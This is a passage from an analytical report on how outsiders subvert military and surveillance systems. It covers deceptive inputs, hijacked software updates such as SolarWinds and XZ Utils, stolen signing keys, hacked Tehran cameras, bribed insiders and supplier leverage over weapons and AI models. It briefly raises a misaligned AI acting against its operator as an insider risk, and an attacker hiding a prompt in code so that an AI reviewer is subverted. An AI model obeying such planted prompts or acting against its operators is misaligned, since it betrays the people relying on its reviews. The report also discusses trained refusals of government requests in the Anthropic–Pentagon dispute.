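The risk also depends on how many people are left to check the targets. CSET reports that an American army corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Maven project, says that targeting declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* quotes him in its coverage of a strike list on which the military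 missed a note that one target was a school. He says a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that these systems can lead to misidentified targets even when a human is formally in control.

Analysts disagree about how new the danger is. Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI has the same kinds of weakness as other computer systems, but that the consequences grow as armies rely on it more. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) examines how attacks on military AI could affect escalation, trust and the ability to identify an attacker. Identifying an attacker would be especially hard after a false report. If American forces had boarded the ship, investigators would have had to work out whether the chatbot had made a mistake or someone had misled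 it, while China demanded an explanation.

### What the attacker gains

Deceptive inputs usually neutralise a sensor only briefly. A patch that hides one lorry from a drone does not hide the next lorry, and the attacker has no control over the drone once its camera points elsewhere. One pattern may work on every machine in a fleet, but the attacker has to show it to each one. An attacker can also neutralise a system with false alarms. If a camera network reports a wanted man fifty times a day and he is never there, the police will soon stop responding.

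Decoys and false records can do more, because they can direct fire at a target the attacker has chosen. But they can only make an enforcer do what it would do if the false information were true. A guard who shoots intruders might be tricked into shooting the ruler's own courier, but the same trick won't get him to open the armoury. An attacker who controls a machine's commands doesn't have this limit. It is rarer still for deception to make an enforcer reveal information, although an attacker who lures a drone within reach and captures it may recover whatever it has recorded.

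The owner can often respond quickly once he knows about the trick. He can photograph a patch and train the model on it, or add a second kind of sensor. A plain wooden launcher gives off no engine heat, so a thermal camera may expose it. To counter such sensors, decoy makers have added heaters and radar reflectors. The owner can also require a person to confirm each target, but this slows the system down, and the person may be looking at the same false picture.

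## Hijacked updates, remote access and the people who hold the keys

An outsider can give a machine orders directly, instead of deceiving it, if he can change its software by hijacking an update or log in as its operator through remote access. Remote access means any channel that lets a maker or operator read a machine's data or command it from a distance.

### How an update reaches a machine

Software for a drone or a camera network goes through roughly the same steps as software for an office computer.

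| Step | What happens | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Programmers change the source code, the version people can read, and add components that others wrote | A bribed or planted programmer adds something harmful, or a component already contains it |
| Review | A colleague reads the change and approves it | The reviewer is careless, or works for the outsider |
| Building | A server turns the source code into files the machine can run | An intruder on the server alters the files |
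| Signing | The developer attaches a cryptographic signature | A thief has the key, or the developer signs a file that someone has already altered |
| Distribution | A server sends the update to the fleet | An intruder holds the update back, or sends an old version with known flaws |
| Verification | The machine checks the signature | The checking software has a fault, or someone has replaced the key it checks against |
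| Installation | The machine swaps the old software for the new | A technician with access to the machine installs something else |

Code signing uses a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The developer keeps the private key secret, and every machine carries the matching public key. The developer's software first reduces the update *m* to a short fingerprint called a hash, *H*(*m*), which changes completely if anyone alters a single character of *m*. It then computes the signature

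*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*))

and sends out *m* and *s* together. The machine calculates the hash of the file it has received and installs the file only if

Verify(public key, *H*(*m*), *s*) = true

Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce an *s* that passes this check, so an outsider who alters an update on its way to the fleet can't get it accepted. But a valid signature proves only that someone able to use the private key signed this exact file. The signer may not have known what was in it, and the check can't distinguish a thief's signature from the owner's.

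### A compromised build at SolarWinds

A backdoor in ordinary software is a hidden way in for an intruder. In 2020 Russian spies put one into updates for Orion, a network-monitoring program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, attributes the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

The intruders had been inside SolarWinds' systems since at least January 2019. That October they tested whether they could insert code into Orion while the build server was assembling it. They then inserted the backdoor into versions released between March and June 2020. According to the company, the intruders never changed the stored source code, so a reviewer could have read all of it without finding the backdoor. SolarWinds signed and shipped the altered files without knowing about the backdoor, and customers' machines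 accepted the signature because it was valid.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the altered versions, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the intruders. Among the rest, the intruders seem to have targeted only the few that interested them, including nine federal agencies, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. SolarWinds had an interest in a low estimate, but it says US government figures are consistent with its own.

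The intruders had good reason to hold back, because any victim who noticed them could warn all the others. The security company FireEye warned them in December 2020, after it found the backdoor while investigating a break-in at its own network.

An army that keeps its drones off the internet would have some of the protection the isolated servers had, but it would not be protected against hidden code that acts on a set date.

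### A false contributor at XZ Utils

The outsider who attacked XZ Utils, a free program for compressing files, used access that the project had given him. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites an analysis that found nearly 30,000 software packages for Debian and Ubuntu, two widely used versions of the Linux operating system, relied on the program. Its main developer, Lasse Collin, maintained it as an unpaid hobby.

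In late 2021 someone calling himself Jia Tan began sending in small, useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same operation, complained that Collin was too slow. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) reports that Collin told one of them Jia Tan would have a bigger role in future. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could approve changes himself. He released his first version in March 2023 and controlled the project's website by January 2024, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025).

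He put the backdoor into two releases in February and March 2024, hiding it in files that looked like test data. It would have given its owner control of servers through the program that administrators use to log in remotely. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) found malicious code in only eight of his changes. He had written more than 500 patches for various projects, and most of his work looked like a keen volunteer's.

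Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in late March because logins on his test machine took about half a second too long. Test versions of several Linux systems already contained it, but most of the stable versions that companies run did not. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The operation took as long as developing a human agent often does, but the outsider gained the trusted post instead of recruiting the man who held it.

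### Microsoft's stolen key

In May and June 2023 a hacking group with links to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador in Beijing. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official American inquiry.

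This key signed login tokens, not updates. When a user logs in, Microsoft's system issues a signed token, and the mail server opens the mailbox for whoever presents it. With the key, the hackers could make tokens for other people's accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open company and government accounts too.

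A stolen key is hard to notice because the owner still has a copy. The State Department found the intrusion through an alert its own staff had written. The alert relied on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft then investigated 46 explanations for the theft, including a corrupt insider and a secret quantum computer. Nine months later, it still did not know how or when the hackers had got the key.

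These hackers only read mail, so in this report's terms they turned the mail system into an informer. If a fleet uses signatures to authenticate its commander's orders, someone who stole the signing key could redirect the machines without altering their software.

### Robots that share a key

Some robots already on sale have much weaker protection. Unitree, a Chinese company, is one of the largest makers of walking robots. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report that its G1 humanoid sent sensor readings and data about its condition to remote servers every five minutes without telling its operator. They also found a flaw in the wireless set-up process that gave an intruder full control of the robot. The keys meant to protect that process were the same in every unit, so anyone who extracted them from one robot could use them on the others.

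*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of published research, reports that the set-up flaw affected several humanoid and four-legged Unitree models. It also reports that the older Go1 robot dog had a remote channel that let outsiders spy without logging in. In September 2025 Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes for the newly reported problems.

The data transfers could be ordinary diagnostics, and neither work establishes that the Chinese state received anything. But a maker with a permanent connection to its robots, or anyone who breaks into its servers, may be able to do more than read the robots' data. The survey also covers a four-legged robot that allied military forces use for reconnaissance and guarding perimeters. Spain's cybersecurity institute disclosed several serious flaws in it in October 2025, and someone who got hold of the robot might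 have been able to reach its controls. No enemy is reported to have done this in the field.

### Tehran's street cameras

Foreign intelligence services have had more success with cameras. Iran installed tens of thousands of them in Tehran in response to waves of protest, and it uses those in the metro to identify women without headscarves. On 28 February 2026 an air strike killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at a meeting with senior officials. *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent. Israel hacked it* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Israel had used the city's cameras to help track him.

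A person briefed on the operation told the agency that Israel had access to almost all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years and copied their data to its own servers. At least one camera showed where people parked near the leadership compound. Software helped the Israelis work out who guarded the officials, where the guards lived and how they drove to work.

Both of the agency's sources for the operation were anonymous, and the Israeli prime minister's office did not comment, so the figure of "almost all" is uncertain. It is much more certain that outsiders could get into the cameras. One group published footage from Tehran's Evin prison in 2021, and another claimed in 2022 to have hacked over 5,000 cameras in and around the city. In September 2025 a senior member of Iran's parliament said that Israel controlled all the cameras at the capital's intersections. Iran kept using them, and Srivastava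 and Miller (2026), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي.. مخاوف استغلال كاميرات المراقبة المرورية للتجسس*, an Arabic edition of a Financial Times report, write that it installed more during the protests of December 2025 and that Israel got into the new feeds in real time.

The cameras kept doing their full job for Iran while Israel used their footage, whereas a police informer has to find time to meet his handler. The footage did not replace human agents, though. Srivastava and Miller report that Israel combined it with other intelligence, including from people. Amit Assa, a former officer of Israel's domestic security service, told the Associated Press that cameras matter most for confirming who is present before a strike.

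An outsider also needs a way to search what he has stolen. Older software could look for a face or a number plate, while newer AI tools can search a huge archive for a scene described in ordinary language, such as two men handing over a bag. According to Srivastava and Miller, Iran has hacked cameras in Israel but has gained little, because it cannot analyse so many pictures. NEWSru.co.il's *Выявлен взлом сотен камер наблюдения возле стратегических объектов* (2026) reports that hackers entered more than 250 cameras in Israel between April 2025 and April 2026. Israel's cyber authority confirmed that one of them, which overlooked a chicken coop, had revealed the movements of security forces, according to Walla's *מאות מצלמות נפרצו בישראל* (2026).

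After Khamenei's death, the fear that a separate camera system protecting President Putin could be used to spy on him was enough to make Russia switch off parts of it. Russia turned them back on only after engineers had checked the system and tried to isolate it completely from the internet.

### Paying and planting technical staff

An isolated network still needs people to install and maintain it, and the Los Angeles Times notes that a single disloyal insider can compromise such a network. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that Dutch intelligence had recruited an engineer to carry a sabotage program, Stuxnet, into Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection. The program made centrifuges break while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong.

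The better-documented cases come from criminal trials and company disclosures, and most involve stolen information. Saudi Arabia recruited two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015. Ahmad Abouammo, who handled relations with prominent users in the Middle East, took a luxury watch and large payments from a Saudi official and looked up private details of critics of the Saudi government. Ali Alzabarah, an engineer, looked at the data of more than 6,000 accounts, according to US prosecutors. He flew to Saudi Arabia a day after his managers confronted him. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and the court ordered him to give up $242,000.

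Criminals paid much less for access to Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange. Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customer records. The breach affected 69,461 customers. A lawsuit alleges that one employee of a contractor in India photographed records on her screen for $200 a picture. The support staff could read records but could not move anyone's money, so the criminals used the details to impersonate Coinbase and trick its customers. They also demanded $20 million from the company, which refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest. Coinbase estimated that the breach would cost it $180 million to $400 million.

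Some outsiders offer employees larger sums to alter a system. In 2020 a Russian man promised a worker at Tesla's Nevada factory $1 million to put malicious software on the company's network. The worker told Tesla, which informed the FBI, and agents arrested the man. The offer had revealed the plot to someone who could report it, as an approach to an army officer would.

Insiders also go looking for buyers. Peter Williams ran a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for Western governments. He pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing at least eight of the tools and selling them to a Russian broker. He received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency for them.

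North Korea has used false or stolen identities to get thousands of its own technical workers, mostly living in China and Russia, into remote jobs with foreign companies. An Arizona woman, Christina Chapman, helped some of them get work at 309 American companies by keeping their work laptops running in her house, so they appeared to be in the United States. The scheme brought in more than $17 million, and in 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. The main purpose was to earn wages for the North Korean state, but the access can be worth more than the wages. The US Justice Department says that in 2024 an overseas participant in such a scheme got into the files of a California defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment, and that the files included technical data under arms-export controls.

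An engineer's price depends on different things from an officer's. In the inequality from the first section, *p* was the enforcer's estimate of the ruler's chance of survival. A programmer at a foreign supplier will probably keep his salary if the ruler falls, so news from the front that lowers *p* does little to lower his price. His price is lower if he is poorly paid or believes that nobody checks the logs. He can also do his part months before a crisis, and he never has to face a crowd or an enemy.

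These cases show that outsiders can bribe, plant or recruit people with the kind of access they would need to hijack a fleet of armed machines, though none of the cases involved a bribed engineer doing so.

### Approval, hardware, builds and vetting

The most direct protection against a corrupt signer is to require a second one. Suppose an outsider has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting any given key holder, independently of the others. If one signature is enough, he has a 1 per cent chance of getting a bad update approved. If any two of three key holders must sign, and *c* is the chance of corrupting each one, his chance is

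3*c*²(1 − *c*) + *c*³

or about one in 3,400. Requiring two signatures from only two people would lower this to one in 10,000, but either of them could then block every update. San Francisco had a similar problem in 2008, when Terry Childs, its principal network engineer, refused for days to give up the passwords to the city's network. With two of three, one stubborn or missing key holder cannot stop the others.

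The calculation assumes that the key holders are independent, but they may share a boss who can order both to sign. It also assumes that they read what they sign. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) argues that under a two-of-three rule Jia Tan would have had to compromise a second key holder or get his release past an inspection. The paper acknowledges that this analysis is theoretical. An inspector might well have missed code hidden in a file of apparently meaningless test data.

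To prevent theft, a developer can keep the private key inside a hardware security module, a device that signs files but never releases the key. A thief then cannot copy the key and has to steal the device or get access to it for each signature. The module will still sign whatever an authorised system sends it, so it would not have stopped the altered SolarWinds updates. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* also recommends a public log of all signatures. If machines refuse any update that is missing from the log, a thief cannot use a stolen key without leaving a trace. An army would probably have to keep such a log secret, so fewer people could check it.

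Reproducible builds guard against a compromised build server. Several parties build the same source code separately, and if the process is exactly repeatable, they should get identical files. A difference means someone has tampered with a build or something has gone wrong. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments with different login details and compares the results, so an intruder would have to make the same change in all three to avoid detection. The comparison does not help if the source code is already malicious, since every build will then contain the same backdoor. In XZ, part of the backdoor was in the packaged release but not in the public source code, so comparing the two could have exposed it. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) mentions a tool that developers have since written to help with this check.

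AI models are harder to check this way. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve a model before it enters service, and that its owner regularly compare the hash of the running weights with that of the approved version. This would reveal a swapped model. During training, however, the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare against. Developers also usually can't repeat a training run exactly, so auditors have difficulty ruling out tampering.

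Vetting is meant to keep disloyal people away from all of these steps. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) quotes government practitioners who said it was important to know who had developed their software. But Collin knew Jia Tan only as someone helpful on a mailing list, and many companies hired North Koreans who had borrowed a real American's identity. Even a thorough background check covers only a person's past. Robert Hanssen sold secrets to Moscow while a senior FBI official with access to the bureau's counterintelligence files.

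Developers increasingly use AI models to write and review code, which makes these models another kind of insider. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that most official rules on insider risk still refer to people. The researchers are mainly concerned that a model might act against its operator's wishes, and they recommend testing and continuous monitoring. An outsider could also subvert a model that reviews updates, without paying a bribe, by hiding a prompt in the code it reads.

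## The leverage suppliers keep over weapons and military AI

A supplier can restrain a force without breaking into its systems, because most buyers still depend on the supplier after the sale. In 2021, for example, the departure of foreign contractors grounded most of Afghanistan's Black Hawks. The times below are rough because they depend on what the user has in reserve.

| What the supplier controls | What the user loses without it | How soon |
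|---|---|---|
| Spare parts | Machines whose parts have worn out | Weeks to years |
| Maintenance | Machines with faults that only the maker's staff can repair | Days to months |
| Mission data | The ability to recognise new enemy radars and missiles | Months |
| Satellite links | Contact with distant units and drones | Seconds |
| Cloud accounts | Stored data and the software that searches it | Minutes, or a notice period |
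| Licence terms | The legal right to certain uses, though the machine still works | The date in the contract |
| Model refusals | Tasks that the developer trained the model to decline | The day of installation |
| Updates | Repairs for known faults, and compatibility with newer equipment | Months |

### Off-switches and slow decay

An off-switch would let a supplier disable a machine instantly from a distance. The clearest public examples are civilian. In 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm vehicles from a dealer in occupied Melitopol and hauled some to Chechnya, where they found that someone had locked them remotely. In 2023 Polish security researchers reported that trains made by Newag contained code that stopped them from moving after a stay in a rival firm's workshop. Newag denied responsibility. Such locks are feasible, but nobody has publicly shown one in a major exported weapon.

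Dependence works more slowly and needs no hidden code. Let *s* be how long a force can keep going after the supplier stops, and *r* how long it needs to bring a substitute into service. It then has to do without for

max(0, *r* − *s*)

An air force with six months of spare parts that needs four years to introduce another fighter has a gap of three and a half years, during which its aircraft will fail gradually. A unit that loses its satellite link immediately and needs an hour to set up another has a gap of only an hour, but that gap can do more harm if it comes in the middle of an assault.

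### The F-35 dispute of 2025

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the American company Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and many of its allies. In early March 2025 the United States stopped giving Ukraine military aid and intelligence for about a week, and European buyers of the F-35 began to ask what the Americans could do to their aircraft. Joachim Schranzhofer, a spokesman for the German defence firm Hensoldt, told the newspaper Bild that talk of a "kill switch" in the F-35 was more than a rumour. He offered no technical evidence, and his company supplies radar for a rival fighter. He added that the Americans could ground the jets more easily by blocking their mission-planning system.

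Buyers were the first to respond to claims that the F-35 has a kill switch. On 7 March the Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block its F-35s by interfering with their electronics, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use them in its own defence, according to TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*. *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours* reports that Belgium's defence chief said he had no indication that a remote shutdown was possible. Lockheed Martin pointed journalists to these statements, and its *About the F-35* calls the kill switch a "false narrative". After two allies said they were reconsidering which fighters to buy, the Pentagon office that runs the programme also flatly denied that a kill switch exists, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

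All of them had reasons to be reassuring. The makers wanted to sell aircraft, and the buyers had to defend expensive purchases to their voters. A government without the full source code also can't rule out a hidden function. But the burden of proof was on the people who alleged a switch, and they never showed that it existed.

The denials did not address buyers' dependence on the supplier. According to an official statement quoted by TWZ, the programme relies on worldwide logistics, with spare parts circulating among user countries. An expert told Fortune (2025) in March that the F-35 needs constant American-controlled upgrades to operate in combat, and that delays could make a whole fleet inoperable. The programme office promised every user full support, but that promise would be least reliable in the kind of dispute the buyers feared.

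Mission data is the hardest part for a buyer to replace. The aircraft identifies a radar by comparing its signal with a library of known signals, which American and allied specialists prepare at an air base in Florida. A jet with an old library can still fly, but it may not warn its pilot about a missile battery whose radar signals have changed.

Suppose a country has 40 working F-35s and, once its spare parts run out, loses the use of a tenth of the remaining jets each month. It would have 21 working jets after six months and 11 after a year. The decline could be faster, because the F-35 is hard to maintain even with full support. The US Government Accountability Office found that only about 55 per cent of the American F-35 fleet could fly a mission in March 2023.

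The American government controls the exports, so it would decide whether to cut a buyer off, and the full effect would probably take months. A determined owner can hold out for years, as Iran did with its American F-14 fighters. It had received 79 of them before the 1979 revolution, after which the United States stopped supplying parts. Iran took parts from some aircraft to repair others, bought parts through smugglers and learned to make some itself. It flew F-14s throughout its eight-year war with Iraq and kept some in service for decades, though far fewer than it had bought.

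Canada signed a $13 billion deal for 88 F-35s in 2023 but had committed money for only 16 when it began to look at alternatives in March 2025. By August, Canadian defence officials had argued strongly for buying all 88, according to sources cited by Fortune (2025). Ordering a European jet as well would have made Canada less dependent on Washington but required two sets of parts, simulators and trained mechanics.

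### Starlink over Ukraine

Starlink is the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukrainian forces have used it since the first days of the 2022 invasion to talk to each other, share drone video and direct artillery. SpaceX decides where its satellites provide service, so within moments it can change what a unit can do.

In the best-known episode, in September 2022, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. According to the corrected account by Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, Starlink coverage near the coast had never been active, and Musk refused an urgent request to turn it on. Isaacson had first written that Musk ordered engineers to cut coverage there. Musk said that agreeing to the request would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. The drones lost their connection and washed ashore, according to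 Isaacson.

Musk seems to have ordered working terminals switched off later the same month. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the command, that he had told staff to cut service in areas including part of Kherson province, where Ukraine was counter-attacking. At least a hundred terminals lost service, and a Ukrainian official said that an attempt to encircle Russian troops stalled as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it. Ukraine retook the area in November 2022, so the outage at most delayed its advance.

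In early 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had also taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones, and that it had never intended the service to be a weapon. Ukrainian units kept using it on some drones, so the limit was either partial or temporary.

Musk wrote in March 2025 that Ukraine's whole front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, and that he would never do so. Ukraine had few alternatives. The European operator Eutelsat had fewer than 1,000 terminals there that spring, while Starlink had about 50,000. Radio and fibre-optic cable can replace some links over short distances, but units need to have them ready before the satellite service stops.

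### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping service, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Microsoft ordered an outside review nine days later. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

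Microsoft's executives made this decision under pressure from journalists and their own staff. It came seven weeks after the first report, although disabling the accounts was presumably quick once they had decided. Smith said that Microsoft had reviewed its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. A cloud company that promises not to read its customers' files may learn how they are using its service only when someone else finds out.

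The delay also gave the unit time to leave. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said that Microsoft's decision had done no operational harm. The official had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because storage is easy to replace and the unit could copy its data before it lost access. The surveillance probably continued without Microsoft, which left its other contracts with the Israeli military in place.

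### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with Claude Gov, a version of its language model for national security work, from March 2025. The contract allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these terms at first. It gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

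That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

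At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The label became formal on 3 March, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

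The Pentagon gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, who had also led the negotiations. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, and that the company wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon phone them when it needed an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon before it imposed the label that the company had no objection.

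Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The law before her defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she found that openly insisting on contract terms was neither. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it.

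Her ruling is the best public evidence on whether a model's developer has an off-switch. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems, or see what anyone typed into it. Michael had warned in a sworn statement on 17 March that the company might shut Claude off during an operation. In a second sworn statement a week later, he mentioned only the danger from future versions.

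On 25 September the other court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Its opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), applies a law covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority counted training a model to decline certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges noted that Claude had already refused some requests from government users. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical system would "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for a company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

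There is little evidence of refusals. Lin's order describes a 2025 case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and says that Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. But the majority's concern is real for a commander, who can't test every request in advance and may discover a refusal only when he needs an answer.

The two courts' technical points are compatible. Anthropic cannot switch off a model it has delivered, but it decides how the next one behaves. The Pentagon can test the new model and refuse to install it, but it would then be left with the old one while other countries' models improve. Anthropic's leverage is therefore much more like that of the F-35's suppliers, whose mission data goes out of date without updates, than like an off-switch.

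By November 2026, the label that the appeals court had upheld was still in force, but the one Lin had struck down was not. On 13 October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

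On the same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are broader than the two limits in the court records. He also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Anthropic had listed its shares the day before at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, so the label had not crippled the company.

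In this case the buyer cut off the supplier but could not quickly stop using its model. CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. The 180 days ran out at the start of September, and that month the Pentagon was still preparing to move its classified work to other models. It had other suppliers ready. Michael said the Pentagon had integrated "all the biggest AI companies" within a few months, according to Military Times.

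### A check on abuse or a private veto

A ruler who replaces his officers with machines no longer has to fear that officers will refuse his orders, but he may still need a cloud company or an AI developer. The limits these suppliers set can partly replace the officers' refusals. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former American officials argue that no developer can keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a ban.

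Opponents of this leverage object that nobody elected the suppliers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a vendor that supplies something essential and then reserves control over lawful military uses. If the supplier is foreign, its own government may also be making the decision. Suppliers can also obstruct a good cause, as Musk seems to have done when Ukraine was retaking its own territory.

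A supplier's leverage depends largely on when it sets the limit. A state that reads a restriction before signing a contract can buy from someone else, but troops who lose their link during an attack cannot. Anthropic's two written limits were therefore much less of a veto than the reported order over Kherson. Granting exceptions by phone would have been closer to a veto, but Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms.

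A refusal also stops little if a competitor will do the work. Unit 8200 could apparently turn to Amazon, and Hegseth could turn to other AI companies. Supplier limits therefore work mainly when the buyer has no good alternative, which is also when a supplier's veto is most dangerous. They are weakest against the supplier's own government, which can threaten to seize the product by law or to ruin the company's other business.

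### What the remedies cost

**Domestic production** removes a foreign government's veto, but a private domestic supplier can still have one, as an American company like Anthropic can over the Pentagon. Production is also rarely entirely domestic. In 2022 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s for about a month after discovering that a magnet in each engine's starter system contained a Chinese alloy. A smaller country that builds its own fighter must pay for the whole design and spread the cost over far fewer aircraft.

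**Source access** gives the buyer the code and the legal right to change it, so its own engineers can make repairs. The supplier will charge heavily for this or refuse, because the code may be its most valuable property. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the Pentagon published a coherent strategy for acquiring such rights in AI systems, then undermined it by threatening Anthropic. Source code is of limited use for an AI model, because changing the model's behaviour reliably takes the weights, suitable training data and people who know how to use them.

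**Stockpiles** increase *s*, the time a force can keep going. They work well for parts that can be stored for years, but they tie up money in parts the force may never use. A force can't stockpile a satellite link or next year's data on enemy radars.

**Buying from several vendors** reduces *r*, the time needed to find a substitute. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 10 per cent chance of withdrawing in a given year. The chance of losing all three is one in a thousand, but the chance of losing at least one is 27 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a buyer with a single supplier. The buyer therefore faces more frequent but smaller disruptions. The suppliers' withdrawals may not be independent, however, if they all rent the same data centres or answer to the same government. Each supplier also adds accounts and software connections that an intruder could attack, as *The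 Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026) points out.

**Locally held weights** prevent the supplier from cutting off the buyer's model. The buyer must run its own computers, guard the weights against theft and accept that the model will fall behind unless someone trains a better one. Any refusals trained into the model remain until the buyer retrains it, which the licence may forbid.

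## What it costs to turn one enforcer or a whole force

A bribe turns one soldier, and the outsider has to pay again for the next. An attack on a shared model or an update server costs roughly the same whether the fleet has a hundred machines or a hundred thousand. The simple cost model below compares the two using only illustrative inputs, and real prices follow it.

### Bribing people one at a time

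Let *n* be the number of people the outsider wants to turn and *b* the bribe each one accepts. Let *a* be the cost of one approach, including the go-between and the time spent finding out who might agree, and *s* the share of approaches that succeed. Turning one person takes 1/*s* approaches on average, so the total cost is

*n*(*b* + *a*/*s*)

If the bribe is $2,000, an approach costs $500 and half the approaches succeed, each person costs $3,000 and 1,000 people cost $3 million.

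Keeping the plot secret is harder than paying for it. Suppose each approach has a probability *e* of exposing the plot, perhaps because the target reports it. If the approaches are independent, the plot stays hidden with probability

(1 − *e*)^(*n*/*s*)

Turning 1,000 people takes 2,000 approaches, and if *e* is one in a thousand, the plot has a 13.5 per cent chance of staying secret. The chance is 82 per cent for a plot to turn 100 people and even for a plot to turn about 350.

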